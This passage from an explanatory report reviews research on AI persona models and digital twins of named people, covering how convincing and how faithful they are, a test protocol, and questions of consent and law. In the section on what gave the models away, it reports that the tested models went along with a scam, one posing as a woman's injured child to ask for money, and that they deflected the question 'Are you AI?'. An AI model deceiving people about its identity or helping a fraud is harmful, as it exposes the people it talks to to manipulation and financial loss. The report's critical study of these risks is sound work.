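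Participants could notice only so much, though, because the biography on their screen was the same paragraph the model had used. From it they could infer that a government minister was unlikely to attack the government, but not whether this minister had ever made this argument. An answer written for any minister of the same party might have scored just as well, and the experiment had no condition to rule this out. The results were similar among participants who said they knew the speaker from past appearances, but there were too few of them for the differences to be statistically significant.

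People who saw both answers also judged about half of the pairs dissimilar in content and about a third similar. Herbold and colleagues read 50 of the 255 dissimilar pairs. In 21 of them, both speakers had addressed the question but argued differently. In 14, the panellist had dodged the question and the model had answered it, and in 2 the reverse happened. In the remaining 13, the model took a different position from the panellist. If those 50 pairs are typical, about 13% of all the invented answers gave the panellist a different position from the one they took on air.

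The 14 dodged questions also matter. A politician who avoids a question has usually decided not to take a public position. The model's answer supplied one, and participants could easily have found that answer more relevant.

The most important result is that invented answers were no less believable when they departed from what the panellist had said. The correlation between an invented answer's similarity to the real one and its authenticity rating was −0.16. A panellist might have been willing to make some of the invented arguments on another night, but we can't tell from the ratings which ones. Convincing an audience is therefore no evidence of fidelity. If a company advertised "Ask Ruth Hale" by saying that nine out of ten councillors took its answers for hers, it would have shown that councillors find the answers plausible, but not that Hale would give them.

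The participants missed clues in the style as well. The real panellists often said "I think", a phrase that almost never appeared in the model's answers. The model's answers also had more abstract nouns, a wider vocabulary and more words repeated from the question. A program that classified the answers as real or invented was right 89% of the time.

### Judges who know the person

Unlike television viewers, who know a politician from a distance, friends and relatives can compare a model's replies to their years of conversation with the person. Three research teams have tested whether this helps them tell the two apart.

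In *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues built models of 12 people and recruited 114 judges who knew them. A judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then decided which it was. Some models were commercial chatbots given instructions and a sample of the person's messages. Others were versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned on the person's message history. Most had a memory system that looked up facts about the person's life.

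| Who was chatting | Conversations | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 93 | 42% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 108 | 44% |
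| The real person | 285 | 71% |

The judges accepted the real person in 71% of conversations and the best model in 44%. The model's rate should be compared with that 71% rather than with the 50% expected from random guessing, because the judges sometimes rejected even the real person. They could tell the two apart to some degree, but they still accepted a small, cheap model in almost half of the conversations.

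Closeness to the person mattered less than one might expect. Judges who often texted the person did better, as did those with more experience of AI. Friends and siblings who seldom texted the person struggled, presumably because they knew how the person talked but not how they typed.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared friends with strangers as judges. A volunteer contributed about 72,000 private messages from ten years and answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about personal opinions. Five versions of Qwen2.5, a small Chinese model from 2024, answered the same questions. Judges then ranked the six replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's, so a judge guessing at random would put the real one first about 17% of the time. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers given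 a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

The friends ranked the real replies first more often than any model's. The strangers instead clearly preferred the replies of an untrained version with a memory of the volunteer's messages. One example suggests why. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big cities and gave one reason. The reply from the version the strangers preferred weighed up both and sounded a little wistful about small towns. That could seem more human to a stranger but too diplomatic to a friend.

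This is the clearest evidence that models fool strangers more easily than friends, but it comes from one volunteer and 12 judges. The statistical tests treat every comparison as independent, although the same few people made all of them. The tests therefore support the conclusion that these seven friends could pick out this volunteer's replies, but not that friends in general can.

### The Personal Imitation Game

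In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's friends could imitate them better than a model does, which neither of those teams had asked. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats by text with two people for up to ten minutes, knowing that one is a particular friend and the other is pretending to be that friend. The judge then chooses which one is the real friend, and guessing would be right half the time.

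The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends. They then built a model of the lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions, a personality test, a short autobiography and a searchable archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations. Twenty of his friends played without knowing AI was involved. The model competed against a friend who was also imitating the author in one round, and against the author himself in another.

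| The judge's choice | Result | 95% confidence interval | How often guessing would give a result at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person or a friend imitating them | Real person chosen in 17 of 30 | 39% to 73% | 58% |
| The model or a friend imitating the author | Model chosen in 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 34% |
| The author or the model | Author chosen in 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% | 26% |

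None of these results can be told from chance. The last column comes from treating each round as the toss of a fair coin. For the second row, it is the probability of getting seven or more heads, or seven or more tails, in ten tosses:

2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.34

Coin flips would produce a result this uneven in about one experiment out of three, so the result doesn't show that AI imitates people better than their friends do. It also doesn't show that friends cannot tell the author from the model, because the interval in the third row includes a success rate of four in five. If the true rate were 65%, the researchers would need roughly 90 rounds, not 20, to have a good chance of showing that it differed from guessing.

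The design also makes the last two rows hard to compare. The model always faced the friend first and the author later. By the time it faced the author, both players had read its messages, and half of all players had spent a round impersonating the author. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, while a separate copy of the model handled each.

The game's conversation topics limit what a win could prove. The researchers banned personal questions, because asking what the judge got for their last birthday would immediately identify the model. Players instead discussed how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. These topics worked well for starting conversation, but friends are unlikely to know each other's views on such problems. A model could therefore win every round by typing like the person it imitated, even if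 it reproduced none of his opinions.

In the all-human rounds, the group with the closest friendships of the ten never identified the right person, while the next two closest groups always did. With only three rounds per group, this may be luck, but it makes sense that people who know someone well are better both at impersonating them and at spotting an impostor.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Both studies that tried fine-tuning found that it helped a model pass as someone. In *IMPersona*, the fully fine-tuned Llama did far better than much larger chatbots that had only instructions, examples and memory. Training it cost less than $5 in computing. A model trained on 500 examples effectively tied with the best prompted chatbot (25.4% to 25.0%), though *IMPersona* claims that it won.

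Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because all their versions used the same underlying model. Friends comparing pairs of replies preferred the fine-tuned version to the one that only retrieved old messages 61% of the time. They preferred a version that did both to the retrieval-only version 69% of the time and to the fine-tuned version 61% of the time. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, while retrieval helped most with questions about opinions.

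The researchers call this a trade-off between style and substance, but their own example shows that the substance can be uncertain. When they asked what films the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version named action and fantasy, and the combined version said mostly science fiction. The replies differ in the tastes they describe as well as in phrasing and detail, so at least one of them was probably misleading about the volunteer.

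In *IMPersona*, adding memory to the fully fine-tuned Llama raised its pass rate by only two percentage points, less than the margin of error. Shi and colleagues found that memory seemed to help when the conversation turned to the person's life and to hurt slightly on general topics, because the model sometimes forced in a remembered detail where it didn't belong.

The choice of messages also matters. An early version of Wellyanto and colleagues' model was polite and reserved when given only the author's family chats, and aggressively flirty when given only the author's messages from the dating app Tinder. Both versions drew on messages the author had really written, and a cousin might have found the first convincing, or a date the second.

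### What gave the models away

In the Personal Imitation Game, the model was caught more often for overdoing the author's style than for missing it. It had picked up his favourite expressions without learning when he uses them. Friends noticed too many emojis, always in the same pairs, and the greeting "Yo bruh" in three messages with the same format. One pointed out that the model used "let's gooooo" too early, because the author saves it for the end of a conversation.

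The model was also too agreeable. One friend called the players incompetent and got no reaction, although the author "would've pushed back". Others complained that the model repeated points, avoided direct questions and answered several messages at once in a tidy summary. Its instructions to stay on topic may have caused some of this, but it also repeated messages despite being instructed not to.

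Biographical details gave the model away less often, mainly because it mentioned so few. It brought up the Temple of Dendur, an exhibit in a New York museum, to a friend who wasn't sure the author had ever been to New York. A friend recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The model had access to the same exchange but did not follow up on it.

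The prompted chatbots in *IMPersona* were too polished and enthusiastic for people texting a friend. The fine-tuned models had the right tone but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion without warning. Shi and colleagues suggest the models learned this from real chats, where people react to events the text doesn't mention. The most reliable way to expose any of the models was to ask about the present, such as the recent Super Bowl half-time show or where the person was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character and deflected the question. A model with web search could now look up the half-time show, but it would still not know where the person it was imitating was.

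These clues help only people who are looking for them. Every judge in *IMPersona* knew that the other party might be a machine, and the players in the Personal Imitation Game knew that somebody was pretending. In ordinary life, people assume that a message from a friend's account is from the friend. Shi and colleagues found that all the models they tested would eventually play along with a scam. In one exchange, a Claude model posing as a woman's injured child asked her for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. Indistinguishability is the right measure of that danger, since a scam can work whenever the victim believes the message, even if the imitation gets the person's politics wrong.

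All these conversations lasted ten minutes or less. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges talked to a model of one person for weeks or months to see when they detected it. Judges might well detect more models in longer tests, because long-term users of AI companions often complain about failures of memory and continuity, which have little time to appear in a short conversation.

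## Whether the model answers as the person would

Judges often don't know whether a person holds the opinion in a reply, but researchers can check this directly with a digital twin. They collect many of the person's answers, build the twin from most of them, and see how well it predicts the rest. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation", because no set of answers captures a whole person, and argues that a twin only has to be close enough to be useful. How close it must be depends on the use. A market researcher with a thousand twins can tolerate errors that cancel out, but a customer of "Ask Ruth Hale" consults only one twin, so no others offset its errors.

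### Two ways to build a twin

Park and colleagues built the best-known twins from two-hour interviews and first described them in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer followed a script by sociologists that covered people's life stories and their views on current issues. To build each twin, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. They tested the twins on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. The twins matched 68.85% of people's answers, and the people repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, which gives the widely quoted normalised accuracy of 85%. Twins given only a few demographic facts scored 71%.

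Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added twins that also had the person's answers to other survey questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of the person's answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
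| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Models given demographic facts did barely better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Giving them the interview closed half the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers, and giving them both the interview and survey answers closed two thirds. The researchers estimate that an interview contains the answers to about one in ten survey questions and evidence for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

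Brunet considers the original study the strongest evidence that a model can match a particular person, but notes that it tested only recorded answers, not conversation or change over time. Three of the study's researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so tests by other teams are more valuable.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other matters. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1-mini as text, but held back the answers to 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgement. A final survey repeated those tasks to measure how consistently people answered them.

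The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when they answered the same questions again. But random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% of the human score, so the twins covered 56% of the distance between random answers and the human score. Changing the format of the data, telling the model to reason first and fine-tuning it made little difference. Toubia and colleagues did not test a model given no information about the person, so their result doesn't show how much the 500 answers contributed to the twins' accuracy.

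### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues, including several of the people behind Twin-2K-500, made that comparison. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies and registered the outcome measures in advance. The 1,784 people who took part and their twins, which now ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. The researchers compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes.

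| The model's information about the person | Mean accuracy | Share of the distance from random to perfect | Mean correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 32.1% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 31.5% | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 28.3% | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |

Most of the twins' advantage over guessing came from the language model's general knowledge of how people answer. The personal data added this much of the distance from random to perfect:

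(0.748 − 0.734) ÷ (1 − 0.629) = 0.014 ÷ 0.371 ≈ 3.8%

Compared with the 14 demographic facts, the full data added only about 0.5% of the distance, which could easily be chance. If this group's test-retest ceiling was 0.817, as in the earlier survey, the personal data covered about 7% of the achievable distance, which is still very little for more than two hours of questions.

The data helped more with telling people apart, raising the correlation across people from 0.080 to 0.197. That is still weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but the best correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

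Much of the difficulty seems to come from the data. To check this, the researchers trained a conventional prediction program for each outcome, using the same personal data and up to 650 other participants' real answers to the question being predicted. The correlation between predicted and real answers stayed below 0.29. Standard personality scales seem to be weak predictors of whether someone will accept an algorithm that screens job applicants.

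### Five distortions and what they would do to a named person

Peng and colleagues identify five ways the twins misrepresented people. The study's participants were anonymous, so applying these findings to someone like Ruth Hale takes some extrapolation.

The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to that of a model that knew nothing about the person (17.5% of the scale away) than to the person's own (25.2% away). A twin may therefore miss the opinions that make someone worth consulting. If Hale wants to abolish free parking, her model might suggest reducing it modestly after a consultation.

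The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were even closer to those of a model that had only the person's demographic facts, differing by 13.2% of the scale. Suppose Hale votes for a green party but would support a new ring road. Her model's answer might oppose the road because most green voters would. Retrieval could correct this if she had written about the road, but customers often ask a persona model about things its source hasn't covered.

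Representation bias means the twins were more accurate for some people than for others. They did better for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits. A company that sold persona models of a centrist professor and a radical preacher might therefore be selling a much worse imitation of the preacher, and an average score for its whole catalogue would hide the difference.

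The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they imitated, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. In the earlier Twin-2K-500 tests, about 45% of people supported more deportations, but 74% of their twins opposed them. A privacy campaigner's model might therefore tell a client that targeted advertising is mostly harmless. If many persona models run on the same language model, their answers may all shift in the same direction, and public figures who disagree would seem to be converging.

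Hyper-rationality, the last of the five, means that the twins' answers reflected too much knowledge and calculation. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but carries a 5% risk of death. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. Similarly, Hale may distrust any forecast from a consultancy that once misled her, while her model judges it on its merits. The twins reproduced human irrationality mainly in famous experiments, probably because the language model's training data described them. For example, they tended to stick with a default option, as people do, in a classic study but not in a new one. A model could likewise do well on questions from Hale's best-known lecture because the lecture was in its training data.

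Park and colleagues report that richer data reduces most of these problems. Twins given only demographic facts matched a generic model more often (75%) than they matched the person (61%). Twins given interviews and survey answers matched the person more often (73%) than the generic model (64%). They also agreed with the person slightly more than with a demographic stereotype, showed almost no partisan lean, and varied less in accuracy by education and income. Richer data did not reduce hyper-rationality. In games with real money, the twins' choices were still closer than people's to the choices that earn the most.

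The two teams used different models, but the difference in their questions probably explains more of the disagreement. Park's twins often had to predict one social attitude from the person's answers about related ones, whereas Peng's had to answer questions on unfamiliar subjects. Park and colleagues caution that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting someone's exercise habits. Hale's essays on buses should help a model predict her views on road charges, but they are a poor basis for advice on housing.

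### Right on average, wrong about the person

A set of twins can reproduce a population's behaviour without predicting how its individual members behave. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments to see whether twins could replace some of the human participants. In one of these, people choose between a safe and a risky option, and they take more risks when the wording stresses losses instead of gains. The wording shifted people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's choice and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins' choices did not predict which people were more cautious.

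The median correlation of this kind was 0.028. The square of the correlation is the largest share of statistical uncertainty that the twins' answers could remove, even with an unlimited number of twins. In the best of the 12 experiments, the correlation was 0.26:

0.26² ≈ 0.067, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.067) ≈ 1.07

At best, twins would make 100 human participants as informative as 107. Wang and colleagues were interested in the cost of research, but their result matters even more for a persona model, because someone who buys a named person's advice is paying for what distinguishes that person from the average, whereas a survey company may need only the average.

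Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern in several newer models. The twins were fairly good at predicting which statements a person agreed with most, but much worse at predicting which people agreed most with a given statement. On about half of the Twin-2K-500 tasks, the correlation across people was no better than chance. The twins also underestimated high scores and overestimated low ones. More data helped mainly when it was relevant. For predicting personality, a selection of closely related answers worked almost as well as all the data the researchers had.

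Zhang and Ma used surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic and told the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely changed their accuracy, which for one model stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. Telling Hale's model to answer as she would have in 2019 may therefore have little effect. Removing everything she wrote after 2019 is safer, although the underlying language model may still have been trained on it.

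### Tests on public figures

All these participants were ordinary people answering surveys in private. A public figure may have given speeches and interviews for decades, and a language model has probably been trained on many of them, so it starts with far more information. But public figures also choose their words for an audience, and a model that seems to predict their opinions may only be repeating statements from its training data.

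The best test so far is *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026). It collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person, and withheld their names for privacy. The oldest 80% of each person's interviews could be used to build the model, and the newest 20% served as the test. The main comparison covered 100 people and 30,355 questions. One version of GPT-4.1 was given only the person's name, while others were also given a Wikipedia profile or up to 1,000 of the person's earlier answers. Three AI judges compared the models' answers with what the person had actually said.

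Giving the model the person's earlier answers improved its replies modestly. On a five-point scale where 3 means moderate overlap in content, replies based on the name alone scored between 2.2 and 3.3, depending on the judge. Adding the 100 earlier answers most relevant to each question raised this to between 2.6 and 3.5. With 1,000 earlier answers, fewer replies contradicted facts about the person. The share fell from 19.9% to 12.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and from 7.1% to 5.7% with GPT-4o, so a developer could halve the error rate it advertises by changing the judge.

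Contradictions were most common on questions about identity, such as a person's roles and background, and rarest, below 3.5%, on questions about motives and values. However, the judges counted only direct conflicts with what was known about the person, so a vague answer about values would not count as a contradiction. Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a small model on each person's interviews with showing it 100 earlier answers. Fine-tuning made the model's personality more lifelike and improved its results on multiple-choice questions about the person, but increased contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6%.

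Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, used models to imitate the nine justices of the US Supreme Court so that lawyers could practise for hearings. Given a hearing up to a certain point, the models produced the next justice's question. Human raters often found this question more realistic than what the justice had actually said, partly because real justices also make procedural remarks. Five of the eight systems raised at least some aspect of more than 60% of the legal issues in the hearings. But that score pools the questions generated for all nine justices, so it measures how well a system anticipates the court as a whole rather than any one justice.

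The imitation justices were also too accommodating. Zhang and colleagues had the lawyer suddenly concede the case and argue for the other side, which any real justice would notice. The models objected less than 10% of the time. A model of Hale with this weakness might help a council plan a scheme that she would call absurd.

Votes are easier to check than opinions. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used language models to predict how individual members would vote. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), the predictions reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 would be perfect. But members mostly follow their national party, so a model can predict many votes from the party alone. The informative votes are those on which a member rebels. The models also leaned towards the centre-left, as expected from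 the fourth distortion.

### A test protocol for one named persona

A council could not tell from these studies whether to trust "Ask Ruth Hale". With Hale's cooperation, an independent tester could find out as follows.

1. **Fix the claim.** The developer writes down what it will advertise, such as "matches Ruth Hale's views on road charges, parking and buses as of June 2026". It then freezes the model, its instructions and its documents, and agrees a pass mark before anyone sees the results.

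2. **Hold out statements by date.** The developer builds the model from what Hale said before 2026, and the tester asks it questions that she answered in public later. The cut-off must fall after the underlying model's training data ends, and web search must be off, or the model could look up the answers. The tester scores statements that merely repeat her old ones separately, because they test memory.

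3. **Get fresh answers from the source.** Other transport economists write 120 new questions based on what councils ask, including some beyond Hale's expertise. She answers them in private before seeing the model's output, and gives her main reason and how confident she is. She can also say that she has no view.

4. **Test the source again.** Two weeks later, Hale answers 60 of the questions again without looking at her first answers. This gives the test-retest ceiling and identifies questions on which she hasn't made up her mind.

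5. **Run generic baselines.** The same underlying model answers every question as "a transport economist", and then as Ruth Hale without any of her documents. The first baseline shows whether the persona adds anything to ordinary advice, and the second shows whether the documents do.

6. **Press the model in conversation.** The tester rewords questions, flatters the model and slips in false premises. *PICon* (2026) offers a useful format, an interrogation of 50 turns that 63 people also went through, so there is a human standard for consistency.

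7. **Score abstentions.** The model gains a point for matching Hale's position or for declining when she has no view. It loses a point for a wrong position or for inventing one she doesn't have. Declining a question that she would have answered scores zero.

8. **Have the source and independent experts review the answers.** Hale marks each answer as one she would give, one she could accept or one she rejects. Experts who know her work, including at least one who disagrees with her, separately check the facts, reasons and omissions against her record. Neither sees which answers came from the baselines.

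How abstentions are scored can change which model ranks first. Suppose Hale has a view on 80 of 100 questions and none on the other 20.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches her view | 60 | 56 |
| Gives a wrong view | 20 | 10 |
| Declines although she has a view | 0 | 14 |
| Invents a view she doesn't have | 20 | 4 |
| Declines when she has no view | 0 | 16 |
| Share of her 80 views matched | 75% | 70% |
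| Score with abstentions | 20 | 58 |

Model A scores higher on ordinary accuracy because it never declines to answer, but it attributes 40 false positions to Hale, compared with Model B's 14. How much to penalise each error is a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues deduct a full point when a model chooses the opposite of the truth and half a point for other errors, which would also suit a test of Hale's positions. Under any scheme, the tester should publish how often the model declined, since a model could avoid errors by rarely answering.

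A test needs both kinds of reviewer because each has a weakness. Hale knows what she thinks, but she may overrate the model if she earns money from it, or may reject an answer that follows from her principles because she dislikes the conclusion. The experts have less reason to overrate the model, but they know only what she has made public. When Hale and the experts disagree, the tester should report both verdicts.

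With 120 questions and a score near 70%, chance could move the result by about eight percentage points in either direction. A three-point lead over the generic economist would therefore give councils no good evidence that Hale's name made the advice better. The developer also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model or adds documents.

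## Consent: what the person must have agreed to

Ruth Hale could help test "Ask Ruth Hale", see it pass, and still refuse to let anyone sell it. She could also approve a model that fails, perhaps because she needs the money. In either case, "Do you agree?" is too broad a question, because her answer may depend on who uses the model and what it is trained on. She might be glad for students to question a model built from her articles, but object if a car-park operator used it or if the company trained it on her emails.

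### The parts of consent

Someone who agrees to a persona model settles at least eight matters, whether or not anyone mentions them.

| Matter | What Hale might agree to | What a bare "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Her published articles and lectures | Emails, drafts and recordings of private meetings |
| Building | A model that retrieves her passages | Fine-tuning, or use of her work in the company's other models |
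| Topics | Road charges, parking and buses | Housing, elections and her family |
| Audience | Officials at subscribing councils | The general public, her employer and her opponents |
| Commercial use | Subscriptions, with a share for her | Advertising, or sale of the model to another company |
| Duration | Two years | The rest of her life and beyond |
| Updating | New versions after she has reviewed them | A new underlying model that answers differently |
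| Withdrawal | The model goes offline within a week of her request | Copies that customers or partners already hold |

Companies can easily confuse the first two rows. A company that lawfully holds someone's data may still lack permission to build an imitation from it. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with an example from *Star Trek*. An engineer has the ship's computer simulate Leah Brahms, an expert, from her technical records so that he can solve a problem. The simulation becomes personal, and he grows attached to it. When the real Brahms visits the ship and discovers the program, she is furious. She had made her records available, but only for engineering. Young writes that "permission to know is not permission to instantiate". European data protection law similarly limits the reuse of personal data for purposes other than the original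 one.

Withdrawal is the hardest promise to keep, and the difficulty depends on how the developer built the model. If the model retrieves Hale's articles, the company can delete them from the collection. If the company fine-tuned a model on them, her influence is spread through the parameters, and the sure way to remove it is to discard that version. Neither step removes a copy on a customer's computer or advice that a council has already printed. Methuku and Myakala (2025), in *Digital Doppelgangers*, ask whether a company may keep versions derived from a clone after the person deletes it, and doubt that the European right to erasure fully covers clones already in wide use. Hale would be wise to require that the model stay on the company's own servers, where the company can switch it off.

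A right to withdraw is also useless to someone who can no longer exercise it. *Non-death loss and GenAI* considers bots meant to help a caregiver by imitating a living person whose mental capacities are failing. It recommends restricting such bots unless the person agreed in advance or someone can validly decide for them, and reassessing that consent periodically. An agreement that expires unless somebody renews it would give some protection even if nobody did the reassessment.

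### Specific descriptions and opt-outs

California has legislated on how specific a performer's consent must be. Its bill AB 2602 drew on the settlement of the 2023 strike by the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, according to the National Law Review. It is now section 927 of the California Labor Code, which makes a contract clause on digital replicas unenforceable if all of the following are true:

1. The clause allows a replica of the person's voice or likeness to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
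2. The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", and the uses go beyond what fits the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with clear commercial terms that the person signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers digital replicas.

Suppose an actor with no lawyer or union signs a contract that lets a studio use her digital replica "in any production, in any medium, forever". Under California law, the studio could not enforce that clause for new performances recorded since the start of 2025. The law would not stop the studio if her lawyer had negotiated the same clause and she had initialled clear terms. Skadden's *California Enacts Host of AI-Related Bills Designed to Protect Individuals* (2024) gives SAG-AFTRA's agreement as an example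 of one that satisfies the law's union exception. The legislature evidently trusted lawyers and unions to negotiate precise terms themselves, and SAG-AFTRA's agreements do require specific descriptions of use.

The law is therefore most useful to freelancers who accept work online with nobody to read the terms for them. Paul Lehrman's contract claim against Lovo survived because, when he asked, his client promised limits in writing. But the law strikes out only the replica clause, so an actor could escape that clause and still be barred by an exclusivity promise from licensing her replica to a competitor. It also covers only voice and visual likeness, as would the NO FAKES Act, which similarly requires licences to be specific.

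Hale would have to write the equivalent protection into her own contract by describing the permitted use specifically, for example as "Written answers to council officials' questions about road charges, parking and buses, sold by subscription until June 2028". She could then check any particular use against the description, which she could hardly do if the contract said only "AI products and related services".

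An opt-out scheme leaves people to object instead of requiring the company to ask them first. Superhuman used one when it offered an email address to experts who wanted their names removed from Expert Review. Silence is evidence of agreement only if the person knows about the use and can easily object. The argument for opt-out is practical, since asking thousands of people takes time and many never reply, but a company that prints names on its product is well placed to ask the people named.

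Even a company that asks for consent may be tempted to work around a refusal. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, recall that OpenAI asked Scarlett Johansson for permission to clone her voice for ChatGPT. She declined, and one of ChatGPT's voices then sounded uncannily like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different actress. Kozlovski and Makhortykh use the dispute to ask how close a resemblance must be before it requires consent. Johansson cannot own every voice that resembles hers, but a company she has just refused has particular reason to check whether the voice it uses is too close to hers.

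### Danaher and Nyholm's conditions

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a general test for what they call digital duplicates, meaning partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. As Kozlovski and Makhortykh set it out, creating and using a duplicate is permissible if:

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some minimal positive value;
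- people who deal with it know what it is;
- someone takes appropriate steps to reduce harms and risks;
- there is no reason to think that the situation requires the real person's presence.

Meeting every condition of the test is enough to make a duplicate permissible, but a duplicate that fails one is not automatically wrong. Bentley Hensel's DonBot failed the first condition, because Don Beyer never agreed to it, but it was still a defensible way to criticise a candidate who would not debate.

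The consent condition has drawn the most questions. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether a person can revoke consent, and whether this might be like slavery, which nobody can truly consent to. The comparison has some force against a contract that hands over every use of a person's identity for life, but very little against a two-year licence that Hale can end, because she keeps the power to leave that a slave loses. Danaher and Nyholm's phrase "ongoing use" also supports letting a person end the agreement, because it suggests that consent at the start would not be enough.

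Kozlovski and Makhortykh also think the value condition may be too easy to meet. Amusing one user would count as a benefit, while the harms of AI include environmental damage and poor conditions for the workers who prepare its data. This is a fair objection to the condition taken alone, but those harms apply to AI models generally and help little in deciding when a company may imitate Hale.

The last condition covers cases where being honest about the use of AI does not solve the problem. Google withdrew an advertisement in which a father asks its chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to an Olympic hurdler. Viewers objected because a fan letter matters as the child's own effort, however well the software writes. Similarly, a council that has promised residents a meeting with Hale cannot keep its promise by sending her model, even if a large label on the screen identifies it as AI.

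The list doesn't include fidelity. A useful, clearly labelled model that Hale had approved could still give the wrong reasons for her views, and only the general condition about reducing harm would cover this. Fidelity should be a separate condition for a product that sells advice.

Later work makes the test more flexible. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea, Nyholm and colleagues, 2026) treats duplicates as tools for particular contexts. It judges each use by its harms and proportionality, and lets the importance of permission, transparency, authenticity and access vary across fields such as medicine and entertainment. This flexible standard handles the difference between private and commercial use better than a fixed list, but a company can more easily argue its way around it. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*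 argues that the original conditions must be backed by enforceable legal rights and technical control over data. Expert Review supports that view, since the people it imitated learned of it from journalists.

### Would a perfect model need consent?

A developer might argue that consent matters only because models make mistakes:

1. The model always says what Hale would say.
2. A model that always says what she would say misrepresents her to nobody.
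3. Consent is needed only to prevent misrepresentation.
4. Therefore, the model does not need her consent.

The first premise is far from true of current models, and it isn't clear what it would mean where Hale has no settled view. Even if it were true, a model that matched Hale completely would turn down many of the questions that customers had paid to ask, because she would sometimes say "no comment", "I'm advising the other side" or "my fee is £900 a day". If she has refused to license her name, the model would also refuse to work for the company. The developer wants a model that matches Hale's answers but not her decisions about when to give them.

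That gap undermines the second premise, because saying something is an act and Hale has not performed it. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) bases a similar claim on what it calls authorship, a person's interest in being the only source of the actions and performances attributed to them. If the company presents an answer as Hale's, it misreports who acted, even if the content is exactly right.

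The company can avoid saying anything false about Hale by labelling every answer as a prediction, but the answers then no longer carry her authority. In *Avatars as Proxies*, Sweeney (2023) describes the relation between a person and a proxy as established by mutual consent and maintained by other people's recognition. Better prediction cannot replace that consent, just as a man who always knows how his wife will vote still can't cast her ballot. A council could use the labelled answers to prepare for a meeting with Hale, but it could not use them to tell residents that she supports its scheme.

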